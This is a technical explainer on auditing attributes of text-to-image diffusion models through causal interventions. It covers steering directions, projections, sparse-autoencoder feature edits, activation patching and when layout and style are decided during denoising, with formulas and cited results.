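# Auditing image attributes by causal intervention inside diffusion models

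## What is a causal intervention inside a diffusion model?

A text-to-image diffusion model, such as Stable Diffusion, DALL·E 2, Imagen or Midjourney, is a neural network that turns a written prompt into a picture by starting from random noise and removing the noise in small steps. A causal intervention is a deliberate change to one part of that process, with the rest of the set-up kept the same. An auditor might add the concept of glasses halfway through, or switch off one component of the network, and then compare the finished picture with the one the unaltered process makes from the same starting noise.

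Researchers intervene inside diffusion models to learn how pictures get attributes that nobody asked for. The prompt "a portrait photo of a lawyer" leaves open whether the lawyer looks like a man or a woman, yet most pictures will show one or the other. Counting finished pictures gives the frequency of each outcome, but not the point in the process at which the outcome became fixed or the part of the network that carries it. Those are causal questions, and answering them requires changing something inside the model.

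### From noise to picture

Training runs in the opposite direction from generation. Developers take a real picture $x_0$ and mix it with Gaussian noise $\epsilon$, that is, independent random numbers from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. Rahman, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Fairness Auditing Across Guidance Scales in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, give a formula for the mixture at step $t$, which in simpler notation reads

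$$x_t = a_t\,x_0 + b_t\,\epsilon, \qquad a_t^2 + b_t^2 = 1.$$

A preset schedule sets $a_t$, which determines $b_t$. The picture is almost clean when $a_t$ is near 1 and almost all noise when $a_t$ is near 0. The network, $\epsilon_\theta(x_t, t, c)$, estimates the noise from the noisy picture $x_t$, the step $t$ and the prompt $c$. Training adjusts the network's weights $\theta$ to minimize the mean squared error between this estimate and the noise that was added.

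Generation starts from pure noise $x_T$. The network estimates the noise in the current state, a sampling program removes part of it, and these two operations repeat until they produce the finished picture $x_0$. Each round is a denoising step, and the sequence of states is the trajectory. Rahman and colleagues used 50 steps with Stable Diffusion 1.5. Papers number the steps differently. *Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models* (Tinaz, Fabian and Soltanolkotabi, 2025) uses a convenient scale in which $t=1$ is pure noise and $t=0$ is the finished picture, so "early" means $t$ close to 1.

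The seed is the number that fixes the starting noise. Changing either the prompt or the seed while keeping the other fixed produces a different picture (*The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, 2026). Repeating the prompt, the seed and every other setting produces the same picture. Some samplers add fresh noise at each step, and then the auditor has to fix those draws too.

Most current systems denoise a compressed version of a picture instead of its pixels. *Beyond Surface Statistics* (Chen, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2023) describes how the first Stable Diffusion does this. A separate network, an autoencoder, compresses pictures into a smaller grid of numbers called the latent. Diffusion happens in the latent, and a decoder turns the final latent back into a picture. A 512 by 512 colour picture holds 786,432 numbers, while its latent, 64 by 64 with four channels, holds 16,384.

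The prompt reaches the denoising network through attention. A text encoder converts the words into vectors. In a cross-attention layer, each position of the latent grid receives a weighted mixture of information from those vectors, with the largest weights on the words that best match that position. This happens at every denoising step, so an auditor can change the prompt partway through a run and expect the change to affect the image.

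Older models arrange their layers as a U-Net, which shrinks the grid to a coarse version and then expands it again. Skip connections carry detail directly from the shrinking side to the expanding side. Newer models such as Stable Diffusion 3.5 are transformers, which cut the latent into patches and process them as a sequence, often about a thousand patches long. In both designs, a layer's activations are the numbers it computes at a given step and position.

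One more setting affects every step. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, trained a single network both with and without the conditioning information (here, the prompt) by blanking it out at random. During generation the sampler obtains both noise estimates and combines them:

$$\tilde{\epsilon}_\theta(x_t,t,c) = \epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,\varnothing) + w\,\bigl(\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,c) - \epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,\varnothing)\bigr).$$

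Here $\varnothing$ is the empty prompt and $w$ is the guidance scale. At $w=0$ the prompt has no influence, and at $w=1$ the result is the ordinary prompted estimate. Above 1, the sampler pushes past that estimate, which makes pictures fit the prompt more closely and vary less. Ho and Salimans write $1+w$ in place of $w$, so their $w=0$ corresponds to $w=1$ here. Guidance matters to an auditor because, as Rahman and colleagues note, changing $w$ can also shift the demographic make-up of the pictures.

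### Generation as a causal model

A structural causal model is a list of variables, each with a rule that computes it from its direct causes and possibly some outside randomness. Researchers in medicine or economics have to guess at these rules, but in a diffusion model the rules are the program, so anyone who has the program can run it again with one variable changed.

Rahman and colleagues treat Stable Diffusion this way. For a fixed prompt, their variables are the guidance scale $W$, the starting noise $X_T$ and the later states down to $X_0$. An arrow runs from each state to the next, and from $W$ to every state after the first. Writing $do(w)$ for "set the guidance scale to $w$", they define the picture under that intervention as

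$$X_0^{w} = \mathcal{M}(c, X_T, U; do(w)),$$

where $\mathcal{M}$ is the whole model and $U$ is any randomness that the sampler adds on the way. Adding the activations makes the graph finer. At each step the current state and the prompt determine the activations, and these determine the noise estimates. The estimates and the guidance scale then determine the next state. The weights belong to the rules, so an auditor who edits them has swapped one causal model for another.

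All the arrows point forward. A change at one step leaves the earlier states alone and can alter everything after it.

Strictly, $do$ sets a variable to a fixed value, whereas many interventions on activations only add to the value the network has just computed. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) extend the theory from replacing a rule to transforming it, so the theory covers both adding vectors to activations and replacing one activation with another.

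Replacing each state in the graph with a score, such as how masculine the half-finished picture looks, simplifies the graph but leaves out causally relevant information. Rahman and colleagues, who built an audit tool on such scores, tested this with pairs of trajectories whose scores differed by less than 0.005 at step 35 of 50 (counting down, so fairly early). The gaps between their final scores still varied widely. Two runs with nearly the same score at one step may therefore respond differently to the same intervention.

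### Reading an activation and setting it

An auditor can record a diffusion model's activations and examine them, or go further and train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict an attribute of the finished picture from them. A causal intervention is a different kind of experiment, in which the auditor sets an activation and observes the effect on the picture. Much of the recent interpretability literature is about distinguishing interventions from recording and probing.

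Chen and colleagues used both probing and intervention on the same model. They generated pictures with Stable Diffusion in 15 steps and trained linear probes on its activations to predict which pixels of the finished picture would belong to the main object. By the last step the probes reached a Dice score (overlap, from 0 to 1) of 0.85, against at most 0.30 for probes on a network with random weights, which showed that the activations contained this information. To test whether the model used it, they shifted the object's outline by about a hundred pixels and adjusted the activations during the first five steps until the probe's output matched the shifted outline, keeping the prompt and starting noise the same. The object largely followed the edit. In 1,851 altered pictures, the median overlap between the object and its new outline was 0.69, against 0.46 for a null baseline.

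They report that editing the activations at late steps does not effectively move the object, even though probes can decode its position very well at those same steps. An auditor may therefore be able to decode information from the activations without being able to use it to control the image.

A probe can mislead in several ways. According to the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), it may pick up something that merely goes along with the attribute, later layers may never use what it finds, and a powerful enough probe can fit noise. A probe can also miss information that the model uses. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports both kinds of error in image-recognition transformers that count objects. A probe reads the count accurately from some final-layer activations, although replacing them changes nothing. Replacing certain middle-layer activations flips the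 answer even though probes recover little from them, so a poor probe score does not prove that a layer is irrelevant.

Reading a network's activations is still useful for choosing where to intervene. In *Interpreting Diffusion Model Activations in Natural Language*, Yamamoto, Yoshida and Shimizu (2026) trained a language model to answer questions about the final picture from the activations of Stable Diffusion 3.5, including questions about details the prompt never mentions, such as the colour of a letter A. They used it to rank 1,375 components of the network by their estimated contribution to an attribute. To test the ranking, they generated pairs of pictures from the same noise with prompts that differed in one respect, such as a red door and a blue door, and swapped the outputs of the top four components. The attribute switched in 56% of cases on average across five attributes, compared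 with 7.5% for four random components. Nobody checked the judgments of the language model that assessed the pictures against human ones, but it assessed both groups and the gap is wide.

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, use Judea Pearl's ladder of causation to explain what an auditor can claim from a result like this. Observation supports claims about association, and intervention supports claims about what a change does on average under the tested conditions. A counterfactual claim concerns a single case, such as whether a particular output would have been different. Evidence from one rung is not enough to support claims on the rung above. A successful edit shows that changing the activation changes the picture, but it does not show that the auditor has found the only place where the model represents the attribute.

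Joshi and colleagues consider counterfactual claims about language models largely unverifiable without controlled supervision. Such claims seem easier to check in diffusion models in one respect, because an auditor who has the seed can run the intervention from the same starting noise and see what that image would have been. The result applies only to that image and does not yet show how the intervention would affect images from other prompts.

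### Where an auditor can intervene

*DreamReader* (Prakash, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026), a software toolkit for such experiments, treats the text encoder, the U-Net, the latents between steps and the decoder as places to intervene. For an audit, it is more practical to group interventions by the access they require.

| What the auditor changes | What the auditor needs | Inside the network? |
|---|---|---|
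| Prompt, from a chosen step onward | Control of the sampling loop | No |
| Guidance scale | One setting, chosen before the run | No |
| Intermediate state | Permission to read and overwrite the latent between steps | No |
| Activation | White-box access, meaning the weights and activations themselves | Yes |
| Weights | A copy of the model that the auditor may alter | Yes |

Görgün, Sammani and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Concept Dynamics in Diffusion Models via Prompt-Conditioned Interventions*, intervene only by changing the prompt partway through generation. They begin with "a realistic photo of a person", switch at a chosen step to a prompt for an old person, and let the run finish. A vision-language model then judges whether the person looks old, and they calculate the share of successes for that step over many seeds. The method works on both U-Nets and transformers because it doesn't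 access the network's internals. It does need a sampler that accepts a new prompt mid-run, which a website with a single prompt box does not offer.

Activation edits are more specific and less predictable. Prakash and colleagues trained an edit to add spectacles, using about a thousand prompts with and without them, and applied it to the cross-attention layers of SDXL-Turbo, a fast version of Stable Diffusion. The edit worked in the shrinking half of the U-Net for a photo of Simba and best in the expanding half for Jack Sparrow, and it did not work well for some prompts. Tinaz and colleagues needed large edits to move objects. They suspect that skip connections and the empty-prompt estimate used in guidance carried the original information past the point they had changed. If a weak edit has no effect, that may mean only that the original information reached the image another way.

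Changing the weights is the least local intervention, since the new weights act at every step and on every later prompt. Yamamoto and colleagues used a separate LoRA, a small trainable add-on to the weights, for each attribute they wanted to strengthen.

An outside auditor may have none of this access. Rahman and colleagues propose that the provider carry out a prescribed set of runs and give the auditor the trajectories, seeds and settings to check and analyse. This eases the access problem, but the auditor must rely on the provider to have run what it says it ran.

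### Hidden attributes

Most attributes worth auditing are ones that a user would not expect from the prompt or the provider's description. Some are simply unstated, such as perceived masculine presentation, which Rahman and colleagues measure with an automatic classifier in their fairness audit. "Perceived" is the right word because the picture shows no real person whose gender could be scored correctly or incorrectly.

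Others are attributes that the provider says it has removed. Concept erasure edits a model so that it no longer generates a particular concept, such as an artist's style. The edited model may have lost the concept, or it may still contain it but no longer produce it from ordinary prompts. *What Remains After Concept Erasure?* (2026) first confirms that the original model produces the concept and the edited one does not, then injects activation patterns from the original into the edited model. The runs with and without injection use the same weights, prompt, starting noise and evaluator, which is whatever decides whether the concept is present.

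The remaining kind concerns a particular picture's history: which model made it, when, and from what material. Two files with identical pixels can have different histories. The causal model above describes runs that the auditor starts with a known seed and prompt, but the auditor has neither for a picture found on the internet. Inversion can estimate the starting noise by running denoising backwards, but intervening on a new run changes only the new picture.

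### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. An auditor has found a concept direction for glasses, a vector that seems to make glasses appear when added to the activations. The auditor picks 100 seeds and runs each one three times with the prompt "a photo of a person reading", using the same evaluator for all 300 pictures.

| Run | Pictures with glasses, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| No intervention | 12 |
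| Glasses direction added | 71 |
| Random direction of equal size added | 15 |

The effect of the concept itself is 71 − 15 = 56 points, the difference between the injection and the matched random control. The control is needed because any push to the activations disturbs the picture, and a disturbed picture of a reader may gain glasses for reasons unrelated to the direction of the push. Comparing the injection with no intervention gives 71 − 12 = 59 points. The extra three points could be disturbance or chance, and 100 seeds are too few to tell. The correction is small here, but if the random direction had produced 40 pictures with glasses, the concept's effect would have been 31 points, and a report of 59 would have been badly wrong.

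"Equal size" needs a careful definition, because Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) found in *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* that unscaled vectors in one family of language models ranged from 12% to 27% of the length of the activations they altered, depending on the model. They therefore set every injection to a fixed fraction of the activation's length, and accept a direction as causal only if random directions don't produce the effect.

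A single random direction is also a weak control, because it may happen to represent something meaningful. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026), again on language models, used 20 random directions for each comparison. The real directions had a mean effect of 0.124 on the paper's scale, while the controls, which included vectors of equal length and vectors computed from shuffled labels, stayed near zero. Matching the length rules out the size of the change as the explanation. The paper notes that this does not show the direction is the model's only representation of the behaviour.

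The auditor reuses the same seeds because some starting noise leads to glasses more readily than other noise, and fresh seeds for each run would mix that luck into the comparison. *FlowCred* (2026), a paper on training video generators, gives the variance of a difference between two averages over $M$ shared seeds:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat{\Delta}) = \frac{\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2 - 2\sigma_{12}}{M}.$$

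The $\sigma^2$ terms are the variances of the two outcomes, and $\sigma_{12}$ is their covariance, which is zero when the seeds are independent. In the example, the standard error of the 56-point difference would be 5.8 with independent seeds. If all 15 seeds that show glasses under the random direction also show them under the glasses direction, sharing seeds lowers the standard error to 5.0. If none of them do, the covariance is negative and sharing seeds raises it to 7.4. *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?* (2025), which studied economic simulations, reports that outcomes sharing a seed often move together. It also treats the seed as the unit of randomisation, so the auditor has 100 observations here, not 300.

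With shared seeds, the auditor can also compare the three pictures from each seed side by side and check whether the readers who gained glasses grew older too.

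## How is a concept injected or removed during denoising?

An auditor can change an activation in four main ways: add a concept direction to it, project a direction out of it, scale or zero a single feature, or overwrite it with the activation from another run. All four keep the weights, prompt, seed, sampler and guidance scale fixed, but they differ in how much of the activation they change. In the table, $x$ is the activation at one layer, step and grid position, $v$ is a concept direction of length 1, and $z_i f_i$ is the contribution of one feature of a sparse autoencoder, explained below.

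| Operation | New activation | What stays the same at that position |
|---|---|---|
| Add a direction | $x + \alpha v$ | Everything at right angles to $v$ |
| Project a direction out | $x - (v\cdot x)\,v$ | Everything at right angles to $v$ |
| Zero a feature | $x - z_i f_i$ | The contributions of all other features |
| Copy from another run | $x_{\text{source}}$ | Nothing |

### Directions at the bottleneck

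The bottleneck of a U-Net is the layer where the grid is smallest, between the shrinking half and the expanding half. In *Diffusion Models already have a Semantic Latent Space*, Kwon, Jeong and Uh (2022) called the activations there h-space and found that adding certain vectors to them changes a recognisable attribute, such as a smile. The same vector had much the same effect on different pictures and at different steps, and a longer vector had a stronger effect. Kwon and colleagues tested this on models that each generate one sort of picture, such as faces, dogs, churches or bedrooms, and not on text-to-image models.

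Their method also changes the sampler. In the notation of the previous section, a sampler that adds no fresh noise computes the next state from an estimate of the finished picture and an estimate of the noise:

$$x_{t-1} = a_{t-1}\,\hat{x}_0 + b_{t-1}\,\hat{\epsilon}, \qquad \hat{x}_0 = \frac{x_t - b_t\,\hat{\epsilon}}{a_t}.$$

Suppose an edit changes the noise estimate $\hat{\epsilon}$ by $\delta$. The first term changes by $-(a_{t-1}b_t/a_t)\,\delta$ and the second by $+b_{t-1}\,\delta$, so the two changes nearly cancel. With $a_t = 0.60$ and $a_{t-1} = 0.62$, they are $-0.827\,\delta$ and $+0.785\,\delta$, which leaves $-0.042\,\delta$. *Unsupervised Discovery of Interpretable Directions in h-space of Pre-trained Diffusion Models* (2023) gives an equation that avoids this cancellation by using the edited activation only for $\hat{x}_0$ and the original activation for the second term. In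 this example, the edit's effect within the step becomes about twenty times larger.

The asymmetry requires two passes through the network at every step. *Discovering Interpretable Directions in the Semantic Latent Space of Diffusion Models* (2023) compared edits with and without it and found that rescaling the direction instead gives very similar pictures. The rescaled version seems preferable for an audit because it changes the activation without changing the sampler's rule.

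As *The Evolving Nature of Latent Spaces* (2025) points out, some information in a U-Net bypasses the bottleneck. Newer transformer models have no bottleneck. Many later methods therefore edit cross-attention layers or the output of whole blocks.

### Projecting a direction out

*CASteer* (Gaintseva, Oncescu and colleagues, 2025) finds a concept's direction by running a model on pairs of prompts that differ only in the concept, such as "a picture of a man" with and without "baroque style". It records the output of every cross-attention layer at every step, averages these outputs over the grid and the pairs, and subtracts the average without the concept from the average with it. This gives a separate direction for each layer and step.

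To remove the concept, they could subtract a fixed multiple of the direction everywhere. But "a furious man" contains more anger than "an angry man", and some patches of a picture contain more of a concept than others, so any fixed multiple would be too much in one place and too little in another. They measure the amount present with a dot product and subtract in proportion:

$$x' = x - \lambda\,\max(v\cdot x,\,0)\,v.$$

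Setting $\lambda = 1$ reduces a positive component along $v$ to exactly zero. The maximum leaves a patch unchanged if its activation points away from the concept. In SDXL, a larger version of Stable Diffusion, the dot product between a patch's activation and a Snoopy direction was high for the patches that became Snoopy and low for every patch in pictures of Pikachu or a dog.

The formula is correct only if $v$ has length 1, but the normalisation printed in the paper divides the difference vector by its squared length. A difference vector of length 2 would then be scaled to length ½, and the projection would remove only a quarter of the component. Reimplementations should divide by the length instead.

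### An example in three dimensions

This example uses an activation with three numbers, though real ones often have 1,280 or more. Let the activation be $x = (1, 2, 3)$, the glasses direction be $v = (0.6, 0.8, 0)$, and the old-age direction be $u = (0, 1, 0)$. Both directions have length 1. The auditor adds $5v$ to $x$ and then projects $v$ out of the result.

| | Activation | Glasses ($v\cdot x$) | Old age ($u\cdot x$) |
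|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (1, 2, 3) | 2.2 | 2 |
| After adding $5v$ | (4, 6, 3) | 7.2 | 6 |
| After projecting $v$ out | (−0.32, 0.24, 3) | 0 | 0.24 |

The projection subtracts $7.2v = (4.32, 5.76, 0)$, which removes both the 5 units of glasses the auditor added and the 2.2 units that were already there. Subtracting $5v$ instead would undo only the addition and restore the starting point.

Adding five units of glasses also raises the old-age reading by four, because the two directions overlap ($u\cdot v = 0.8$). If later layers use the component along $u$ to determine age, the person will look older, although the auditor asked only for glasses. The third coordinate is at right angles to $v$, so it stays at 3.

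### Sparse autoencoders

Learned directions overlap in this way. In *CASL*, He, Xiong and colleagues (2026) lengthened the kind of smile direction Kwon and colleagues used. The faces smiled more, but their identity, hairstyle and apparent gender also changed. Researchers use sparse autoencoders to separate such mixed attributes.

The version that Tinaz and colleagues train on Stable Diffusion 1.4 has an encoder and a decoder:

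$$z = \mathrm{TopK}\bigl(\mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}(x-b))\bigr), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b = b + \sum_i z_i f_i.$$

The encoder turns the activation's 1,280 numbers into 5,120 coefficients. ReLU sets negative coefficients to zero, and TopK then zeroes all but the $k$ largest, where $k$ is 10 or 20. The decoder rebuilds the activation as a sum of its matrix's columns $f_i$, each weighted by its coefficient $z_i$. Each column is a concept vector that the auditor can add or subtract, and $z_i$ measures how much of that concept is present.

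The training data come from 200,000 prompts in LAION-COCO, a collection of machine-written captions for web pictures. Tinaz and colleagues record a block's update (its output minus its input) at each grid position and train the autoencoder to reconstruct it with minimal squared error. An extra loss term trains long-unused features to reconstruct part of the remaining error, since otherwise many would never activate again. Training the autoencoder on the bottleneck's updates took about 20 minutes on a single graphics card.

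This training doesn't name concepts such as bees or beaches, so the features need labels afterwards. Tinaz and colleagues generate pictures from 40,000 fresh prompts and use standard vision software to name and outline each object. They then compare each outline with the region where a feature is active. If the overlap, measured as the shared area divided by the combined area, exceeds 0.5, the feature gets the object's name. This label shows only that the feature and the object occur together. The method scales better than asking a language model to summarise the captions of a few dozen pictures, but several features may get the same name, and some respond only to a corner or an edge of the picture, whatever it shows. Styles have no outline, so for "cartoon" and "painting" the researchers also inspected the pictures that activated a feature most.

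### Editing features

Tinaz and colleagues use one edit to move objects and another to change style. Let $\Delta_{ij}$ be the block's update at grid position $(i,j)$, $C$ the set of features labelled with the object, and $S$ the region where the object should go. The printed formula for the spatial edit is

$$\tilde{\Delta}_{ij} = \begin{cases}\Delta_{ij} + \beta\sum_{c\in C} f_c & \text{inside } S\\[2pt] \Delta_{ij} - \sum_{c\in C} f_c & \text{outside } S.\end{cases}$$

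They describe this as equivalent to setting the object's coefficients to $\beta$ inside the region and to zero outside it. It isn't, because the coefficients are missing. Setting a feature to zero means subtracting exactly what it contributes, so the exact edit is

$$\tilde{\Delta}_{ij} = \begin{cases}\Delta_{ij} + \sum_{c\in C}(\beta - z_{ij,c})\, f_c & \text{inside } S\\[2pt] \Delta_{ij} - \sum_{c\in C} z_{ij,c}\, f_c & \text{outside } S.\end{cases}$$

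If a bee feature has a coefficient of 3 somewhere outside the region, the printed formula leaves 2. Where the coefficient is 0, the formula produces −1, which pushes away from bees where there were none. This is the usual case, since at most 20 of the 5,120 features are active at any position. With strengths as large as theirs, the addition inside the region probably produces most of the effect, but an auditor who wants to test removal needs to subtract the feature's actual coefficient. *One-Step is Enough* (Surkov, Wendler and colleagues, 2024) does this by adding $m\,z_i f_i$, where $z_i$ is the coefficient and $m$ is a multiplier. Setting $m = -1$ zeroes the feature.

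The global edit adds one style feature at every position, $\tilde{\Delta}_{ij} = \Delta_{ij} + \beta f_c$. Whether either edit works as intended depends heavily on the denoising step.

Both formulas change the activation directly. The more obvious procedure would be to encode the activation, edit the coefficients, decode them and pass the result on, but the autoencoder's reconstruction is poor. At the bottleneck, with $k = 20$, it explains 63% of the variance at the first step and 57% at the middle and last steps. Passing on the decoded version would discard about two fifths of the variance even if the auditor edited nothing. Write the activation as $x = \hat{x} + e$, where $e$ is the reconstruction error, and let $\tilde{z}$ be the edited coefficients. Adding only the decoded difference gives

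$$x' = x + W_{\text{dec}}(\tilde{z} - z) = (W_{\text{dec}}\,\tilde{z} + b) + e.$$

The edit leaves the error $e$ unchanged, so setting $\tilde{z} = z$ reproduces the original activation exactly. Any change in the picture therefore comes from the edit. However, zeroing features may not fully remove a concept, because $e$ may also contain traces of it.

Cywiński and Deja (2025) also preserve the error term in *SAeUron*, but they make feature coefficients negative. They select features that take a larger share of the total activation in pictures with the concept than in pictures without it. Whenever such a feature is more active than its average, they multiply its coefficient by a negative number and by its average on pictures with the concept. With a multiplier of −1 and an average of 2, a coefficient of 3 becomes −6. Reversing a feature may suppress a concept more reliably than zeroing it,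 but in an audit it mixes the effect of removing the concept with the effect of adding its opposite.

### Copying activations from another run

Activation patching copies activations from one run of the model into another. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024), a guide to patching in language models, explains that the direction of copying determines what can be concluded. If an auditor copies activations from a run that produces glasses into one that doesn't, and glasses appear, those activations were sufficient to produce them. Copying in the other direction tests whether the activations being replaced were necessary. Activations can be sufficient without being necessary when the network can produce the same attribute in another way.

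Copying activations from one run into another replaces everything at the chosen place, including pose and lighting, so the two runs should start from the same noise and have nearly the same prompt. *Training-free Content Injection using h-space in Diffusion Models* (Jeong, Kwon and Uh, 2024) uses this broad effect to put the content of one picture into another by combining their bottleneck activations.

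A narrower method copies selected features from one run into another. Surkov and colleagues ran the prompts "a cute little pig with big eyes" and "a cute little bunny with big eyes" from the same noise, then outlined both animals with segmentation software. They added the pig's most characteristic features to the bunny's run and subtracted some of the bunny's own, which produced an animal with traits of both. They repeated such transfers for nine types of edit. For the same amount of change to the image, transferring features brought it closer to the new prompt than transferring individual neurons or whole activations did. The exception was deleting objects, which often reappeared elsewhere in the image.

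An auditor can also restrict copying to part of the run. *Precise Parameter Localization for Textual Generation in Diffusion Models* (2025) changes the lettering in a picture by copying attention activations from a chosen step onward, which keeps every earlier state identical. The result also depends on which layer's activations are copied. *Vision-Language Binding in In-Context Image Generation* (2026) copies text activations from an editing run into another run of FLUX.2 Klein, a recent transformer that can edit an existing picture. When the edit added a traffic cone to a parking garage, activations from after the eighth block were enough to reproduce both the cone and the garage. In a similar test with a church, activations from later layers gave a less coherent building.

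### Choosing a strength

Activations differ in length between layers, steps and positions, so the same $\alpha$ can change one activation drastically and another hardly at all. Tinaz and colleagues found that no single $\beta$ suited all objects, so they made the strength at each position proportional to the length of the coefficient vector there, $\beta_{ij} = \beta\,\lVert z_{ij}\rVert$. For global edits, they also divided by the sum of these lengths over all positions. The resulting values of $\beta$ are not comparable across edits. They used 4,000 for early spatial edits, 400 for spatial edits in the middle of the run, and 8 or 10 for global edits.

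In *Beyond the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Butt, Skierś and colleagues (2026) rescale each edit in the transformer FLUX.1 to the average activation length of the block that receives it. When fitting the edits, they also drop the roughly 1% of patches with the longest activations, which contain no information about the concept but would dominate the fit.

They also question whether a fixed direction can represent degrees of an attribute at all. From the same noise they generated people at five ages, from preteen to elderly, and hair from straight to coily. The activations for the intermediate prompts did not lie on the straight line between the two extremes. As they increased the strength of a fixed direction, the picture kept its original attribute for a while and then jumped to the new one. Their alternative fits a curve $\gamma$ through the intermediate states, along with a function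 $s(x)$ that locates an activation on the curve. The edit moves the activation along it:

$$x' = x + \gamma\bigl(s(x)+\alpha\bigr) - \gamma\bigl(s(x)\bigr).$$

If the curve is a straight line, this is ordinary addition. In the fastest version of FLUX.1, using the curve lowered the Fréchet inception distance, a standard measure of how much one set of images differs from another, from 47.9 to 28.6. An auditor can still use a fixed direction to compare a concept's presence with its absence, but halving the strength may not halve the attribute.

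### The prompted and the empty-prompt pass

Guidance combines a prompted and an empty-prompt pass at each step, so the auditor has to decide which pass to edit. Suppose an edit shifts a pass's noise estimate by $\delta$. With guidance scale $w$, editing both passes changes the combined estimate by $\delta + w(\delta - \delta) = \delta$. Editing only the prompted pass changes it by $w\delta$. Adding the concept in the prompted pass and subtracting it in the empty-prompt pass changes it by $(2w-1)\,\delta$. At $w = 7.5$, these changes are $\delta$, $7.5\delta$ and $14\delta$.

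Surkov and colleagues saw this pattern when they added a feature for tiger texture in SDXL. The texture was invisible when they made the same edit in both passes, even at twice the strength. It appeared when they edited only the prompted pass, and opposite edits in the two passes worked best. Two audits that report the same strength may therefore have intervened very differently. Cywiński and Deja train their autoencoder on the prompted pass but apply it to both. This probably matters less for removal, because the empty-prompt pass rarely contains much of the concept, so their threshold usually leaves that pass unchanged.

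### One autoencoder per step or one for the whole run

Activations change during denoising, and Tinaz and colleagues train separate autoencoders for the first, middle and last steps. Each autoencoder can fit its own step closely. But features with the same number in two autoencoders are unrelated, so the researchers had to match features across autoencoders by the similarity of their labels.

Cywiński and Deja use a single autoencoder for all 50 denoising steps, and it also worked in 100-step runs. Surkov and colleagues trained theirs on a model that finishes in one step, then applied it without further training to a model that takes 20 or more. *SHIFT* (2026) reports that the activation spaces of diffusion transformers stay largely the same from step to step. A single autoencoder therefore seems good enough for injecting a concept throughout a run.

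A shared dictionary is less good at showing when something changed. In *Residualized Temporal Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Diffusion Models*, Yeung, Poduval and colleagues (2026) switched the prompt at one of four known steps in 1,160 runs and trained a classifier to identify the step from the change in the features. The classifier was right 35% of the time with a shared dictionary and 63% with one dictionary per step, against 25% by chance. The per-step design has an easy advantage because each feature belongs to one step, so its activity reveals the step. Their own design reached 45%. It predicts each activation from the previous one and trains a single autoencoder on the starting activation and the prediction errors. A feature can therefore be followed through the whole run, but it mostly marks a change at one point. They leave open whether these features cause the changes they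 mark.

### Tying features to named concepts

Labelling features after training works only if the autoencoder has learned a suitable one. CASL, by He and colleagues, brings the concept in earlier. They train an autoencoder on the bottleneck of models that generate faces, dogs or churches, using a penalty on the sum of the coefficients instead of TopK and giving it the denoising step as an extra input. They then freeze the autoencoder and learn a linear map from its coefficients $z$ to an edit of the activation $h$, $\Delta h = W_\Delta z + b_\Delta$. The training loss rewards edits that bring the picture closer to a description such as "smiling", as measured by CLIP, a network that compares pictures with text, and penalises other changes. They take the feature with the largest weights in this map as the feature for smiling. To test it, they add its contribution to the edit, $\alpha z_i w_i$,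 where $w_i$ is the $i$-th column of $W_\Delta$, once during generation.

He and colleagues call this the first supervised alignment of its kind in diffusion models, although *SAEmnesia* (2025) had already used supervised autoencoders to link concepts to features so that the concepts could be erased.

An edit's score is the average change in the target attribute divided by the average change in the other attributes, both measured by classifiers. On 32 faces, the smiling edit scored 4.47, compared with 3.36 for the best of five other editing methods and 0.68 for images that were only reconstructed. The margins for the other attributes were small, such as 1.06 against 1.04 for a big nose, and scores varied widely between faces. Because the score uses absolute changes, an edit that removed smiles would score as well as one that added them.

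Editing more than one feature made the smiling edit less precise as the edit strength increased. A classifier given only the top feature recognised smiling 67% of the time, compared with 99% for one given the top 16. Information about smiling is therefore spread over many features, even though changing just one gives the most precise edit.

The vector $w_i$ was also trained specifically to make faces smile, and it differs from the autoencoder's own concept vector $f_i$. The test shows that $w_i$ works when one feature controls its size, which is weaker evidence than showing that the model itself produces smiles through that feature. Subtracting $z_i f_i$ from faces that already smile would more directly test whether the model does so.

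## At which stage of denoising is an attribute decided?

Researchers who ask when an attribute is decided usually mean the last denoising step at which a disturbance can still change it. The answer depends on the disturbance, which may be an edited activation, a new prompt or fresh noise. Without a disturbance, if the sampler adds no fresh noise, the seed, prompt and settings determine the whole picture before the first step.

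Papers also measure time differently. Some count denoising steps from pure noise, while others use the noise level, which is zero at the finished picture. All the times below use the scale introduced earlier, on which $t$ falls from 1 (pure noise) to 0 (the finished picture), so a change at $t = 0.8$ comes a fifth of the way through the run.

### Layout before style in Stable Diffusion 1.4

Tinaz and colleagues first tested how well the activations predict where objects will end up. For 5,000 prompts, they took the strongest sparse-autoencoder features at each grid position and looked up the object names attached to them. The positions whose names were closest in meaning to a noun in the prompt formed a predicted outline of that object, which they compared with its outline in the finished picture. At the first step, the bottleneck's features gave a mean overlap (shared area divided by combined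 area) of about 0.26. If the two outlines were the same size, the prediction would cover about 41% of the object. At that step, the network's estimate of the finished picture shows nothing recognisable.

The overlap rose until about the middle of the run and then levelled off, partly because the reference outlines, drawn by standard vision software, were often less accurate than the late predictions. The late features also became more specific. In one picture of a church, the outline predicted at the last step left out the doors and windows, probably because those areas now had features of their own.

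Even when an object's position is predictable, it may still be possible to change it. To see how long this remains possible, Tinaz and colleagues edited the bottleneck in an early stage ($t$ from 1 to 0.6), a middle stage (0.6 to 0.2) and a late stage (0.2 to 0). Their layout edit tried to confine one of ten objects, such as a dog or a phone, to a chosen quarter of the picture. Their style edit, tested on 1,000 prompts, added a feature for cartoons, beaches or paintings at every position.

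| Stage | Object in the chosen quarter | Picture closer to the target style | Visual change from the style edit (LPIPS) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 80% | 69% | 0.65 |
| Middle | 35% | 93% | 0.39 |
| Late | 23% | 78% | 0.11 |

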